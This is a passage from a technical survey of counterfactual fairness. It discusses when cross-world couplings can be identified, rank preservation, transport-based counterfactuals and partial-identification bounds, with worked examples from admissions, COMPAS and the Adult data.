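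Whether a counterfactual distribution is realizable can depend on details of the graph. Suppose an auditor wants the joint distribution of students' exam scores in group 0 and the same students' grades in group 1. If the group attribute A influences exam scores and grades by separate routes, this distribution is realizable because each mechanism runs only once per student. If both influences pass through the student's school, the same student would have to attend one school for the exam score and possibly another for the grades. The distribution is then not realizable, because the mechanism that determines the school would have to run under both group conditions.

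Corollary 3.8 covers the most important case. If one variable influences another, directly or indirectly, no experiment can sample the joint distribution of the second variable under two different values of the first. Researchers have called this the fundamental problem of causal inference since the 1980s. They usually assume it, but Raghavan and Bareinboim derive it from the assumption that each mechanism runs at most once per unit.

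The coupling that counterfactual fairness needs has this form, with A as the cause and X as the variable it influences. It is a cross-world claim, meaning one about the same person's outcomes under conditions that cannot both occur. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) points out that no experiment can prove or disprove such a claim, so any answer rests on a choice.

Gao and colleagues could observe both decisions on the same profile because a deterministic program has no background variables of its own. The rule still holds, since a second run is formally a new unit, but that run is identical to the first in every respect that affects the decision. A human recruiter who reads the same résumé a second time may be more tired, or may remember it.

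Experiments can also test some parts of A's influence on X. Raghavan and Bareinboim suggest randomising demographic details in online interviews, standardised aptitude tests and the performance reviews of remote workers. If a teacher sees students' names while marking the essays that count towards an applicant's grades, an experimenter can swap the names and measure the teacher's reaction. This tests one step in how the applicant's features came about, but it does not show what she would have written had she grown up in the other group.

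### A simulated college

Raghavan and Bareinboim also tested whether counterfactual data make a practical difference to fairness. They imagined a college that uses two automated models to screen the same CV, one for the first round of admissions and the other for the first round of a scholarship. The college trained both models on past decisions by human committees, which may have shared biases. It wants to be sure that a candidate of race 1 who passes the admissions round but fails the scholarship round would still have failed it as a member of race 0.

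Let Ŷ be the admissions decision and Z the scholarship decision, with 1 for a pass, and let the subscripts show the race that each model perceives. The measure of unfairness is

$$\mu = \left|P(\hat{Y}_1 = 1, Z_1 = 0) - P(\hat{Y}_1 = 1, Z_0 = 0)\right|.$$

The second term combines an admissions decision under one race with a scholarship decision under the other. An ordinary experiment sends the CV to both models under one name, so it never produces this combination. But the college can send the CV to the admissions model under one name and to the scholarship model under another. Each model then runs once, and the pair of decisions is a sample from the distribution in the second term.

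In the simulation, the researchers trained 1,000 classifiers with a penalty based on ordinary experiments, which compared the results when both models were given a race 1 name with the results when both were given a race 0 name. They trained other classifiers with a penalty based on μ itself. Nearly half of the first group had a true μ above 5%, the researchers' threshold for significant discrimination. Nearly all of the classifiers trained on μ stayed within that threshold.

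The ordinary experiment can miss the problem. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of the CVs mention sport and half mention music. Under a race 1 name, both models pass every sport CV and fail every music CV. Under a race 0 name, they do the reverse. If the college gives both models the same name, half of the CVs pass both rounds and half fail both, whichever name it uses, so the experiment finds no difference between the races. If the admissions model is given a race 1 name and the scholarship model a race 0 name, every sport CV passes the first and fails the second, and μ is 50%.

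Even μ compares rates, not individuals. It could be zero if the scholarship model refused one set of admitted candidates under race 1 and a different set of the same size under race 0. To detect that, the college would need the model's decision on each candidate under both races, which Corollary 3.8 rules out for a committee of people. If the model is deterministic software, the college could run it twice. The two-name design is therefore most useful where the decision-makers are people or their software cannot be rerun.

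The simulation also assumes that a candidate's name is the only sign of race at this stage. The test CVs are artificial, and their contents do not depend on race. This assumption removes the arrow from A to X, so no coupling is needed. Raghavan and Bareinboim acknowledge the assumption and consider it easier to defend where applications are highly standardised. If race has influenced the candidates' schools, grades or activities, a low μ shows that names have little effect on the models' decisions, but not that each candidate would have received the same decision in the other group.

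### Graphs whose assumptions are testable

Whether a causal graph makes assumptions that experiments cannot check depends on what its missing arrows are taken to mean. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) defines versions of causal graphs that constrain only the distributions experimenters can sample through counterfactual randomisation. The usual counterfactual reading of the same graph adds constraints that no known experiment can test.

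In the applicant's case, a Markovian model implies that a person's pair of scores in the two groups, $(X_0, X_1)$, is independent of A. The testable version implies only that each score separately is independent of A. Suppose the correlation r between the two scores is 1 for members of group 1 and −1 for members of group 0, but each score on its own has the same distribution in both groups. Then the weaker statement is true and the stronger one is false. No experiment could detect this, because the groups differ only in how the two scores are coupled.

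Yang and Bareinboim describe a trade-off in which graphs with stronger assumptions can support answers to more questions, but researchers can check less of what they assume. They recommend using the weakest graph that is sufficient for the question. A graph with only testable constraints can be enough to find out how a decision-maker reacts to a perceived attribute. That graph cannot express the applicant's question about her own score, so anyone who wants to answer it has to accept some untestable assumptions.

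*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that analysts cannot calculate the coupling from other counterfactual data without further assumptions, even though they can calculate the effects of some experiments without running them. The paper gives an algorithm that takes a graph and any collection of realizable data, and calculates a counterfactual quantity whenever the data and graph determine it. It also proves that no graph makes a quantity outside the realizable layer identifiable from such data, provided that every combination of values has a positive probability and the form of the equations is unrestricted. Under these conditions, the only quantities analysts can calculate exactly from experiments are those that experiments could sample directly.

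One quantity beyond this limit is the probability that an outcome would have had a certain value under a different cause, given the actual cause and outcome. The applicant's question has this form, with her group as the cause and her score of 55 as the outcome. Counterfactual data can sometimes narrow the range of possible answers but cannot reduce it to a single value. The proviso about the form of the equations matters because an assumption such as the additive equation can supply the information missing from the data.

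Researchers have begun to specify which experiments are possible when they define a problem. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, do this for programs that learn which actions work best. Their method takes a list of available counterfactual actions as input, and they warn that a mathematically well-defined counterfactual may still be unavailable to an experimenter. A fairness audit could include a similar list of which mechanisms the auditor can test by editing an attribute and which parts of a person's history nobody can change.

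### Twins, repeated trials and better measurement

Using one twin as a stand-in for the other would get around the limit only if twins shared every background variable that matters. Otherwise, even if researchers found many pairs with one twin in each group, the correlation between the twins' scores would not equal the correlation between one person's two scores. Suitable pairs are also scarce for race and sex, because identical twins nearly always share both, and twins of different sexes are no more alike genetically than other siblings.

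Comparing twins in the same group would show how far this is from true. Suppose that the scores of twins in the same group correlate at 0.8 and those of twins in different groups at 0.6. If the factors twins share are independent of those they don't, the shared factors account for 80% of the variance in scores and contribute 0.6 to r. The remaining 20% comes from private factors, such as a good teacher or an illness. These could contribute between −0.2 and 0.2, because comparing twins can't show how a person's private factors in one group relate to the same person's private factors in the other. So r could be between 0.4 and 0.8, and the applicant's expected score in group 0, which is 50 + 15r, could be between 56 and 62. To choose a value in that range, the researchers would have to assume how private factors carry over from one group to the other.

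Repeated trials compare a person with themselves at another time instead of with a twin. A doctor might give a patient a headache tablet one week and a placebo the next. The second week shows how the patient would have felt without the tablet in the first only if the patient's background variables are the same in both weeks and the first trial has no lasting effect. The doctor can test part of this assumption by giving the same treatment twice. Different results mean that something has changed, while matching results make the comparison more plausible, though the patient might still respond differently to a change of treatment. The assumption may be reasonable for brief, reversible treatments, but it doesn't help with race or sex, because nobody can grow up in one group, return to birth with the same background variables, and grow up in the other.

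Better measurement of U is more promising, because it leaves less of the score to depend on the choice of coupling. Suppose researchers could measure an aptitude that explained 90% of the variance in scores in each group and affected scores in the same way in both. If the rest of the score were independent of aptitude, r would have to be between 0.8 and 1. If the measurement explained all of the variance, there would be no coupling left to choose, and the applicant's counterfactual score would be the score of any member of group 0 with the same measured value.

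This requires assuming either that nothing relevant remains unmeasured or that the remainder carries over in a particular way. The measured factor must also be a true background variable, meaning that A does not influence it. Suppose the researchers measured hours of tutoring, and families in the two groups had different access to tutors. The applicant might then have had a different number of hours in group 0. The researchers would need to know that number, which is the original question asked about tutoring instead of test scores.

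## Assumptions that single out one counterfactual world

Neither records nor experiments reveal the coupling, so an auditor who wants a single answer about the rejected applicant has to assume a coupling. The most common choice is rank preservation, the assumption that a person would hold the same percentile in the other group's distribution as in their own. The applicant's score of 55 is at the 93rd percentile of group 1. The 93rd percentile of group 0 is 65, so the auditor concludes she would have scored 65 in group 0.

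### Matching percentiles

Rank preservation follows from an assumption about mechanisms that does not mention percentiles. Suppose that X = f(A, U), where X is continuous, U is a single number independent of A, and a higher U means a higher score in both groups. An applicant in group 1 with background variable u scores $x_1 = f(1, u)$ and would have scored $x_0 = f(0, u)$ in group 0. The members of group 1 who score no higher than $x_1$ are exactly those with U ≤ u, and so are the members of group 0 who score no higher than $x_0$. Since U has the same distribution in both groups, these two shares are equal. If $F_a(x)$ is the share of group a that scores x or less, then

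$$F_0(x_0) = P(U \le u) = F_1(x_1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_0 = F_0^{-1}(F_1(x_1)),$$

where $F_0^{-1}$ turns a percentile of group 0 back into a score. Neither f nor the distribution of U appears in the result. Two analysts can write very different increasing equations, but if both equations fit the records, they give every applicant the same counterfactual score.

An additive-error model, X = g(A) + U, is a special case of the assumption that X increases with U. If the recorded scores had a standard deviation of 14 in group 1 and 10 in group 0, the additive form would be ruled out, but the quantile formula would still work. If scores were normally distributed with the same means as before, the applicant would be 15/14 standard deviations above her group's mean, and her counterfactual score would be 50 + 10 × 15/14, or about 60.7.

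For any pair of continuous distributions, the quantile formula $X = F_A^{-1}(U)$, with U uniform between 0 and 1, reproduces both and increases with U, so no records of group and score could refute it. Passing every test therefore supports the shape an additive model gives the distributions, but not its coupling, which is how it pairs scores in one group with scores in the other.

The derivation relies on two conditions that are easy to overlook. The first is that the feature is continuous. Suppose instead that the feature is having a degree, and that 40% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have one. Under rank preservation, every graduate in group 1 would also have been a graduate in group 0, but a graduate in group 0 would have had only a 75% chance of a degree in group 1. Some individual answers therefore remain uncertain even though the coupling is fixed. The second condition is that U is independent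 of A among the people in the records. Fawkes and colleagues showed that selection can violate this condition. If weak students in group 1 are less likely to apply than weak students in group 0, the 93rd percentile of group 1's applicants corresponds to a higher U than the 93rd percentile of group 0's, and the formula gives the applicant too low a score.

Rank preservation is plausible for race or sex to the extent that one stable factor, such as aptitude, raises scores in both groups, and group membership shifts the scores of people with the same aptitude by the same amount. It fails if a group's disadvantages fall on its members haphazardly. For example, if only some members of group 1 have a prejudiced teacher, those who do will fall behind classmates they would have outscored in group 0.

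### Identification in invertible models

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study a wider class of mechanisms. A mechanism is bijective if, for each setting of a variable's direct causes, different values of the background variable U give different values of the variable, and every possible value of the variable comes from some value of U. An analyst who knows the equation can then recover U exactly. The class includes additive-error models, location-scale models (X = l(A) + s(A)U with s positive) and post-nonlinear models (X = h(g(A) + U) with h invertible). Two bijective models give the same counterfactuals if and only if their background variables are relabellings of each other, with the same relabelling at every setting of the causes.

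Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that the data determine the counterfactuals of a bijective model in three situations. In one of them, the percentile-matching case, there are no hidden common causes and the mechanism is monotone in a single background variable, in the same direction at every setting of the causes.

If something unobserved influences both the cause and the outcome, an instrument can help. An instrument is a variable that is independent of U and affects the outcome only through the cause. It must take at least as many values as the cause and influence the cause strongly, and the mechanism must again be monotone. An instrument for race is hard to think of, since it would have to change people's race without affecting their scores in any other way.

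In the last situation, a recorded variable Z accounts for all of the dependence between the cause and U. The mechanism must then be invertible and smooth, but it need not be monotone, and U can have several dimensions. However, different values of Z must shift the distribution of U in sufficiently different ways.

Z can take the place of monotonicity. Suppose, for example, that Z is parental education, which raises U and affects test scores only through U. If scores rose with U in group 1 and fell with it in group 0, the children of educated parents would do well in group 1 and badly in group 0, and this pattern would be visible in the records. Outside information of this kind can therefore expose a complete reversal of ranks. It does not establish rank preservation, because the argument assumes that U fully determines a person's score in each group. If luck also affects scores, and a person's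 luck in one group is unrelated to their luck in the other, educated parents could raise scores in both groups while the correlation r between a person's two scores was only 0.9. The theorem also requires derivatives with respect to the cause, so it suits a continuous cause, such as a dose of medicine, better than a protected attribute with two values.

Monotonicity is much easier to defend in the simulated video streaming problem on which Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested their method. The cause is the bitrate, the outcome is the download speed achieved, and U is the capacity of the slowest link. More capacity means a faster download at any bitrate. The simulator also provided the true counterfactuals, so they could measure the method's error. When the bitrates in the training data were random, its mean squared error was about 4% of that of a standard simulator that ignores the effect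 of bitrate on speed. No simulator can provide the true counterfactuals for race and test scores, so the method can't be checked this way there.

### Learned models that fit but disagree

Software can learn structural equations from records by training neural networks to turn random noise into realistic data. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, warn that two such networks can fit the records perfectly and still give different counterfactuals. In their simplest example, a coin flip sets T to 0 or 1, and U is uniform between 0 and 1. Two models both have Y = U when T = 1. When T = 0, one has Y = U − 1 and the other has Y = −U, so Y is uniform between −1 and 0 in both. Consider a person with T = 0 and Y = −0.3. Under the first model, the person's U is 0.7, so Y would have been 0.7 had T been 1. Under the second, U is 0.3, so Y would have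 been 0.3. Both models are invertible, but only in the first does Y increase with U at both values of T.

Several background variables allow even more freedom in choosing a model. A pair of independent standard normal variables forms a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. A model can therefore rotate the pair in one group and not in the other without changing the records. The admissions models do this, with r as the cosine of the rotation angle, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a rotation of about 26 degrees.

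Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also propose a way to measure how much this freedom matters in a given problem. They train one network to fit the data, then train a second to fit equally well while making its counterfactuals as different as possible from the first's. When the outcome increased with a single background variable, any difference in the counterfactuals immediately worsened the fit. On an artificial outcome with two dimensions and two background variables, the fit did not worsen until the mean squared difference between the networks' counterfactuals was about as large as the mean squared change caused by the intervention. The possible error was therefore as large as the effect under study, even though both networks assumed an invertible mechanism. The method can reveal an ambiguity, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists, because the search covers only alternatives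 that the second network's design allows.

### Giving up monotonicity

Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, look for a weaker condition that still determines the counterfactuals. They are motivated by robotics, where the same small disturbance can push an object in opposite directions depending on how the robot is touching it. They keep a fixed causal order and require every mechanism to be invertible once its inputs are fixed.

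Their counterexample, a sign flip like the one in the startup's salaries, shows that this is not enough. If X and U are independent standard normal variables, the model Y = U fits the same records as a model in which Y = U when X is positive and Y = −U when X is negative. But if X = 1 and Y = 2, changing X to −1 leaves Y at 2 in the first model and changes it to −2 in the second.

Tan and colleagues therefore also require that, if another model with the same causal order fits the same data, the translation between the two models' background variables is the same in every context. The models then differ only in how they label those variables, so they imply the same counterfactuals.

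This states precisely what an auditor must rule out, but gives little help in doing so. If any invertible model counts as a rival, the condition fails for practically every model of interest. Given a model with a continuous U, one can build a rival that swaps high and low percentiles of U in one context only. The rival fits equally well, but its translation depends on the context. To use the theorem, an auditor must first exclude such rivals, which amounts to choosing a coupling.

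Their simulations show how much error a wrong assumption can cause. A method that assumed monotonicity had a mean squared error of 0.002 when the true mechanisms were monotone, and 0.73 when their direction flipped at a threshold. Software that Tan and colleagues designed to learn such flips reduced the error in the second case to 0.16. Records can help detect a flip if the analyst knows something about the form of the noise. For example, if U is skewed and the only possible change is a flip, the flip will appear as a mirror-image distribution.

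### Several features at once

When applicants have both a test score and a grade average, they no longer have a single ranking, so "the same percentile" needs a definition. Optimal transport, a way of mapping one distribution onto another, provides one. It pairs each member of group 1 with a position in group 0's distribution so that the average squared distance between them is as small as possible. With one continuous feature, this pairing matches percentiles, so optimal transport is equivalent to rank preservation.

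*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) generalises this idea. Any coupling of the groups' feature distributions, optimal or not, deterministic or not, can serve as a counterfactual rule, without specifying causal relations between the features. But if any coupling is admissible, choosing the one that changes the features least needs a justification, because the smallest change is not necessarily a likely description of how race or sex affects people.

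*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) combines transport with a causal graph. The method adjusts a person's features one at a time, in causal order. It replaces the first feature with the value at the same percentile in the other group. For the second feature, it finds the person's percentile among members of their own group who have the same first feature. It then takes the value at that percentile among members of the other group whose first feature equals the counterfactual value just computed. It continues in the same way through the remaining features.

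A small example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose test scores and grades are normally distributed in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They are independent in group 1 but have a correlation of 0.6 in group 0. An applicant in group 1 has a test score of 1 and a grade of −1, so her total is 0.

| Matching rule | Test score in group 0 | Grade in group 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
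| Test score first, then grade | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Grade first, then test score | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| Both together, at least cost | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0 |

In the top row, her test score stays at 1. Members of group 0 with that test score have grades with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8. Her grade was one standard deviation below average, so it becomes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the school admits anyone with a total of at least 0.5, it rejects her in reality, and the top row is the only one in which it would have admitted her had she been in group 0. The joint answer in the bottom row depends on the distance measure. It moves towards the top row if differences in test scores count much more than differences in grades, and towards the middle row if they count much less.

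Fernandes Machado and colleagues give a simulated case with the same problem. A model gives a person in group 0 a score of 18.24%. The person's score in group 1 would have been 61.40% if the first feature influences the second, 56.34% if the second influences the first, and 56.5% under joint transport. Experiments might test which feature influences the other, for instance by checking whether coaching that raises students' grades also raises their test scores. But even with the right order, matching percentiles at each step remains an assumption.

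They also applied the method to the law-school data, assuming that undergraduate grades influence the entrance exam score, a causal link that Kusner and colleagues' models lack. They predicted whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. For a predictor that used race, they calculated how much higher Black students' predicted probabilities would have been had the students been White. The average increase was 0.372 with sequential transport, 0.373 with joint transport and 0.381 with a method based on quantile regression.

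This agreement provides almost no evidence about the coupling. Any rule that maps Black students' features onto the distribution of White students' features must give the same average counterfactual prediction, because that average is the average prediction for White students. The rules can still give very different predictions for any one student.

An analyst who is unsure of the causal order can average over the possible causal graphs. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes additive errors and no hidden variables, and proves that the data and a graph then determine each person's counterfactual. Different graphs can fit the same data and imply different counterfactuals, so *CAFE* trains a neural network to return a probability distribution that weights the answers from the plausible graphs. If only one graph fits, the ideal distribution narrows to a single value as the data grow.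 That certainty depends on the assumption of additive errors, and the spread of the distribution does not reflect doubt about the coupling.

### Choosing the coupling openly

De Lara proposes first fitting everything the data determine, then stating the coupling separately, as a choice. De Lara calls this procedure normalisation, and for the admissions scores it has three steps.

1. For each group, find the increasing function that turns a standard normal variable into that group's distribution of scores. Here the functions are ψ(e | 1) = 40 + 10e and ψ(e | 0) = 50 + 10e. If the scores were not normal, the functions would be curved. The records determine them completely.
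2. Give each person two standard normal values, $E_0$ and $E_1$, and choose their joint distribution. The simplest way is to choose the correlation r from the earlier admissions models, where r = 1 is rank preservation.
3. Compute the person's scores in the two groups as $X_0 = \psi(E_0 \mid 0)$ and $X_1 = \psi(E_1 \mid 1)$.

The third step reproduces the recorded distributions whatever the analyst chooses in the second. For a model with several variables, the analyst repeats the procedure for each variable along the causal graph. If a cause, such as a dose, has many possible values, the analyst replaces the single number r with a function that gives the correlation between any two doses.

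The first step can be demanding with real data, and De Lara uses neural networks constrained to be increasing. This constraint does not impose rank preservation, because each increasing function describes only one group's distribution and the second step alone determines how a person's two scores are linked. The analyst can therefore fit the functions once and try many couplings with almost no extra work, whereas ordinary structural equations would require a new model for each coupling. Correlated normal values cannot represent every coupling, but the analyst can also use other joint distributions in the second step.

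De Lara considers rank preservation a legitimate choice because it is intuitive and agrees with optimal transport. De Lara also accepts that every practitioner may come to prefer it, as long as they acknowledge that it is a choice.

### How one fairness method justifies its assumption

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* describes a procedure for detecting discrimination against individuals. It assumes additive errors, which single out one counterfactual world. In its main example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. The structural equations give her a male counterpart with a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The procedure then compares the rejection rate among women similar to her with the rate among men similar to this counterpart.

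The paper assumes additive errors for convenience, because they make the equations invertible and counterfactuals simpler to compute. It adds that other equations would work if they gave reliable counterfactuals. Salary records could show that the additive form is wrong, for instance if gender were the only recorded cause of salary and the pay gap widened at higher salaries. The bank could then assume instead that people keep their percentile, but no salary records could show that this woman would have kept hers.

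The paper justifies the model as a whole by agreement. It holds that such a dataset has no true causal model to discover, and that the equations express an agreed view of the discrimination problem. An earlier version of *Counterfactual Situation Testing* describes how stakeholders would settle on a worldview before the analysis, with a field expert drawing the graph and a modelling expert choosing the equations. The modelling expert would then also choose the coupling, perhaps without the others noticing, because the graph they discussed does not show it.

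The paper's moral argument for keeping a person's rank within her own group is based on effort. If women have to work harder than men to reach the same salary, a woman's rank among women reflects her effort better than her rank among everyone. Additive errors alone don't provide this reason for preserving rank. But the argument assumes that all women face similar obstacles. A woman with young children and a woman without may have the same salary after very different amounts of effort, and their shared percentile would hide the difference.

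*Counterfactual Situation Testing* also attaches a confidence interval to the difference in rejection rates, since courts often want a measure of uncertainty. The interval accounts for chance variation among the people compared, but not for the possibility that the male counterpart is wrong. If the woman would in fact have earned 42,000 as a man, the procedure would be comparing her with the wrong men, and a larger comparison group could narrow the interval without correcting the mistake.

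## Bounds, and fairness across several worlds at once

An auditor who has no good reason to prefer one coupling can keep every model that fits the data and report the range of their results. Researchers call this partial identification. The range may still be enough to judge whether a decision was fair. If a school rejected an applicant, and every model gives her at least a 60% chance of admission in the other group, then the decision is unfair to her under all of them.

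### The limits for a pass–fail test

Suppose that 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 pass a pass-fail test, and that nothing unobserved influences both a person's group and their result. How many of the group 1 members who failed would have passed if they had belonged to group 0?

Let q be the proportion of people who would pass in group 0 but fail in group 1. Only 50% of people would fail in group 1, so q is at most 50%. The remaining 70% − q who would pass in group 0 would also pass in group 1. Only 50% would pass in group 1, so 70% − q is at most 50%, and q is at least 20%. Because the background variables are independent of the group, the same limits hold among the actual members of group 1. Half of those members failed, so dividing both limits by 50% shows that between 40% and 100% of those who failed would have passed in group 0.

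Both limits are attainable. All three worlds below fit the pass rates.

| Pass in both groups | Pass only in group 0 | Pass only in group 1 | Pass in neither | Group 1 failures who would have passed in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

The top row is the monotone world, where nobody would pass only in group 1. In the middle row, a person's results in the two groups are independent. In the bottom row, everyone who would fail in one group would pass in the other. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the pass rates of the two groups, the general limits are

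$$\max\left(0, \frac{p_0 - p_1}{1 - p_1}\right) \le P(X_0 = 1 \mid X = 0, A = 1) \le \min\left(1, \frac{p_0}{1 - p_1}\right).$$

Pearl called the middle quantity the probability of sufficiency. It is the chance that a cause would have produced an outcome in a case where both were absent. Here, the cause is membership in group 0 and the outcome is a pass.

Similar limits exist for scores with many values. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, start from the classical Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which limit the joint distribution of two quantities whose separate distributions are known. Pairing people's values in the same order reaches one bound, and pairing them in reverse order reaches the other. In the admissions example, these pairings are the worlds with r = 1 and r = −1.

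If a school admits everyone who passes the test, its rule is unfair in all three worlds. The school wrongs at least 40% of the people it rejects from group 1, though the auditor cannot tell which ones. This lower limit is above zero only when group 0 has the higher pass rate, so it detects no unfairness that comparing pass rates would miss, but it does measure the minimum extent of the harm.

Partial assumptions can narrow the range without reducing it to one world. Suppose the auditor believes that at most 5% of people would pass only in group 1. Since q always exceeds that proportion by 20 points, q lies between 20% and 25%, so between 40% and 50% of the failures would have passed. In *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables*, Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026) develop a general form of such assumptions because bounds without them are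 often too wide to be informative. Data can also refute some of these assumptions. For example, these pass rates rule out the assumption that nobody would pass only in group 0.

### From response types to a fairness test

For larger problems, researchers use a method that Balke and Pearl published in 1997. Once a person's background variables are fixed, each structural equation assigns a result to every combination of causes. If the variables have finitely many values, there are finitely many such assignments, called response types, such as the four in the pass–fail example. Whatever U is, only the proportion of each type matters. The recorded frequencies restrict the proportions through linear equations, and many counterfactual quantities are sums of these proportions. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, can then find the smallest and largest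 possible sums.

When a cause and an outcome each have n values, the linear program has nⁿ · n unknowns, which is 8 for two values and 100 billion for ten (Shu and Li, 2026, *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*). Shu and Li proved explicit formulas for the exact limits on a broad class of probabilities of causation, so the linear program is unnecessary for that class.

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, turned bounds into a test of counterfactual fairness. They assume a Markovian model with a known graph. The auditor chooses a profile, such as a certain age and education, and looks at the members of the disadvantaged group who fit it. Their actual chance of a favourable decision can be calculated from the records. The chance they would have had in the other group is identifiable unless the profile includes a feature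 that A influences and that influences the decision.

When the profile does include such a feature, nobody knows what value it would have taken in the other group, so Wu and colleagues consider every possible value. The highest resulting chance of a favourable decision is their upper bound, and the lowest is their lower bound. Subtracting the actual chance from each gives bounds on the effect of group membership. Given a tolerance τ, the decisions are fair for that profile if both bounds on the effect lie between −τ and τ, and unfair if both are above τ or both are below −τ. Otherwise, the data are not enough to determine whether the decisions are fair.

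Wu and colleagues tried this on 100,000 artificial records from a model they had built, so they knew the true effects. With their tolerance of 0.05, the test gives these verdicts:

| Profile | Lower bound | Upper bound | True effect | Verdict from the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.399 | 0.328 | unfair |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.471 | 0.467 | unfair |
| 3 | −0.082 | 0.147 | −0.038 | undecided |
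| 4 | 0.145 | 0.374 | 0.145 | unfair |

The decisions for profile 3 were within the tolerance, but the bounds could not establish this.

These bounds are valid but can be wider than necessary given the data. In the pass–fail example they would be 0% and 100% instead of 40% and 100%, because they don't use the pass rate in group 0. *PC-Fairness* (2019), by the same three researchers and Tong, returns to response types. Its method gives bounds for any unidentifiable case, including path-specific versions of the criterion, and a single value whenever the quantity is identifiable.

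Wu, Zhang and Wu also used their bounds to repair unfair classifiers. Their algorithm randomly changes some of a classifier's decisions, with probabilities that depend on the person's features. A linear program chooses these probabilities to minimise errors while keeping both bounds within the tolerance for every profile. On the Adult census records, an ordinary logistic regression predicted income with 77.2% accuracy and the repaired version with 69.5%. A predictor restricted to features that sex does not influence reached 66.9%.

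The gain over the restricted predictor is small because the bounds limit how much the classifier can use the features that A influences. If the profile includes every feature the classifier uses, keeping both bounds within τ means that the chance of a favourable decision can vary by at most 2τ, or 10 percentage points here, across all values of those features. With a tolerance of zero, the classifier would have to ignore them altogether, as a Level 1 predictor does.

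Wu and colleagues also tested a Level 3 predictor, based on additive errors. It reached 73.9%, but for some profiles both bounds on the effect of sex were −1, meaning that a change of sex would have reversed the decision for everyone with those profiles. The comparison puts the additive-error approach at a disadvantage, because the researchers had reduced every feature to two values, and a two-valued feature can hardly be the sum of a group effect and an independent error.

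*Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extended the bounds to cases where the data don't determine the direction of some arrows. The method considers each possible set of descendants of A and guards against the worst case. On the Adult dataset, it lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 75.3% and a measure of unfairness from 0.193 to 0.043. But Su, Tan and colleagues calculated the unfairness by randomly picking one of the graphs that fit the data and treating it as the truth, so the figures show how the method performs in a simulated world.

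### Intervals for a criminal risk score

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) allows for hidden common causes as well as unknown couplings. The researchers applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. An algorithm searches for causal graphs that fit the records, and the researchers then discard those that conflict with background knowledge.

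A second algorithm then draws complete structural causal models at random. It gives each defendant values of the background variables that fit the defendant's record, estimates how common each value is, and repeats. With four yes-or-no variables, 17 values for each background variable are enough to reproduce any records and any one of the fairness measures. Each round produces a model and a value for the fairness measure. Rho and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 rounds, kept 4,000, and reported the interval containing the middle 95% of those values.

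They reduced each recorded variable to two values, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. The table gives their intervals, in percentage points, for the change in a defendant's chance of a high score, which is the measure based on Kusner and colleagues' criterion.

| Change | Charge | Prior offences | Effect on the chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 to over 30 | misdemeanour | more than 2 | 2.9 to 36.7 |
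| Under 30 to over 30 | felony | more than 2 | 1.2 to 25.4 |
| Woman to man | misdemeanour | 2 or fewer | 7.9 to 47.4 |
| Woman to man | felony | 2 or fewer | −6.3 to 31.0 |
| Woman to man | misdemeanour | more than 2 | −35.6 to 6.6 |
| Woman to man | felony | more than 2 | −40.8 to −2.0 |

Four of the six intervals exclude zero, which indicates unfairness, but its size is very uncertain. The other two include zero, so even the direction of any unfairness is uncertain. The sampling did not converge for younger defendants with fewer prior offences, so there is no interval for that group.

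For race, the effect is exactly zero because the graph that Rho and colleagues settled on has no arrow from race to the charge, the prior offences or the score. African-American defendants were 25 points more likely than others to have a high score. Under this graph, the whole gap comes from hidden common causes of race and score, such as where people live. An auditor who believes that police treat Black suspects more harshly would add an arrow from race to prior offences and might reach a different conclusion. Rho and colleagues argue that the gap is unfair even if it is not an effect of race, and they prefer a measure that includes it.

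Where the data cannot distinguish between models, the spread of the draws depends on the probabilities the algorithm initially assigned to those models. The 95% range, which omits the top and bottom 2.5% of draws, can therefore exclude worlds that fit the records perfectly. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest draws instead when an auditor wants the worst case.

### Why bounds say little about one person

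Bounds become less useful as the description of a person becomes more detailed. Suppose that a share e of group 1 fits the description, that a share b of group 0 receives a favourable decision, and that the background variables are independent of the group. By the reasoning of the pass–fail example, the proportion of the people described who would have received a favourable decision in group 0 lies between

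$$\max\left(0, \frac{b - (1 - e)}{e}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1, \frac{b}{e}\right).$$

If the description fits half of group 1, a favourable rate of 70% in group 0 gives a lower limit of 40%, as before. If it fits 1% of group 1, the lower limit is zero unless group 0's favourable rate is above 99%, and the upper limit is 100% unless that rate is below 1%. The law-school applicant's score of 55, measured on a continuous scale, fits a vanishingly small share of her group. A coupling can pair that score with either success or failure in group 0 without changing the overall distributions. So if the auditor allows every coupling, the data put no limits on her chance of admission in the other group.

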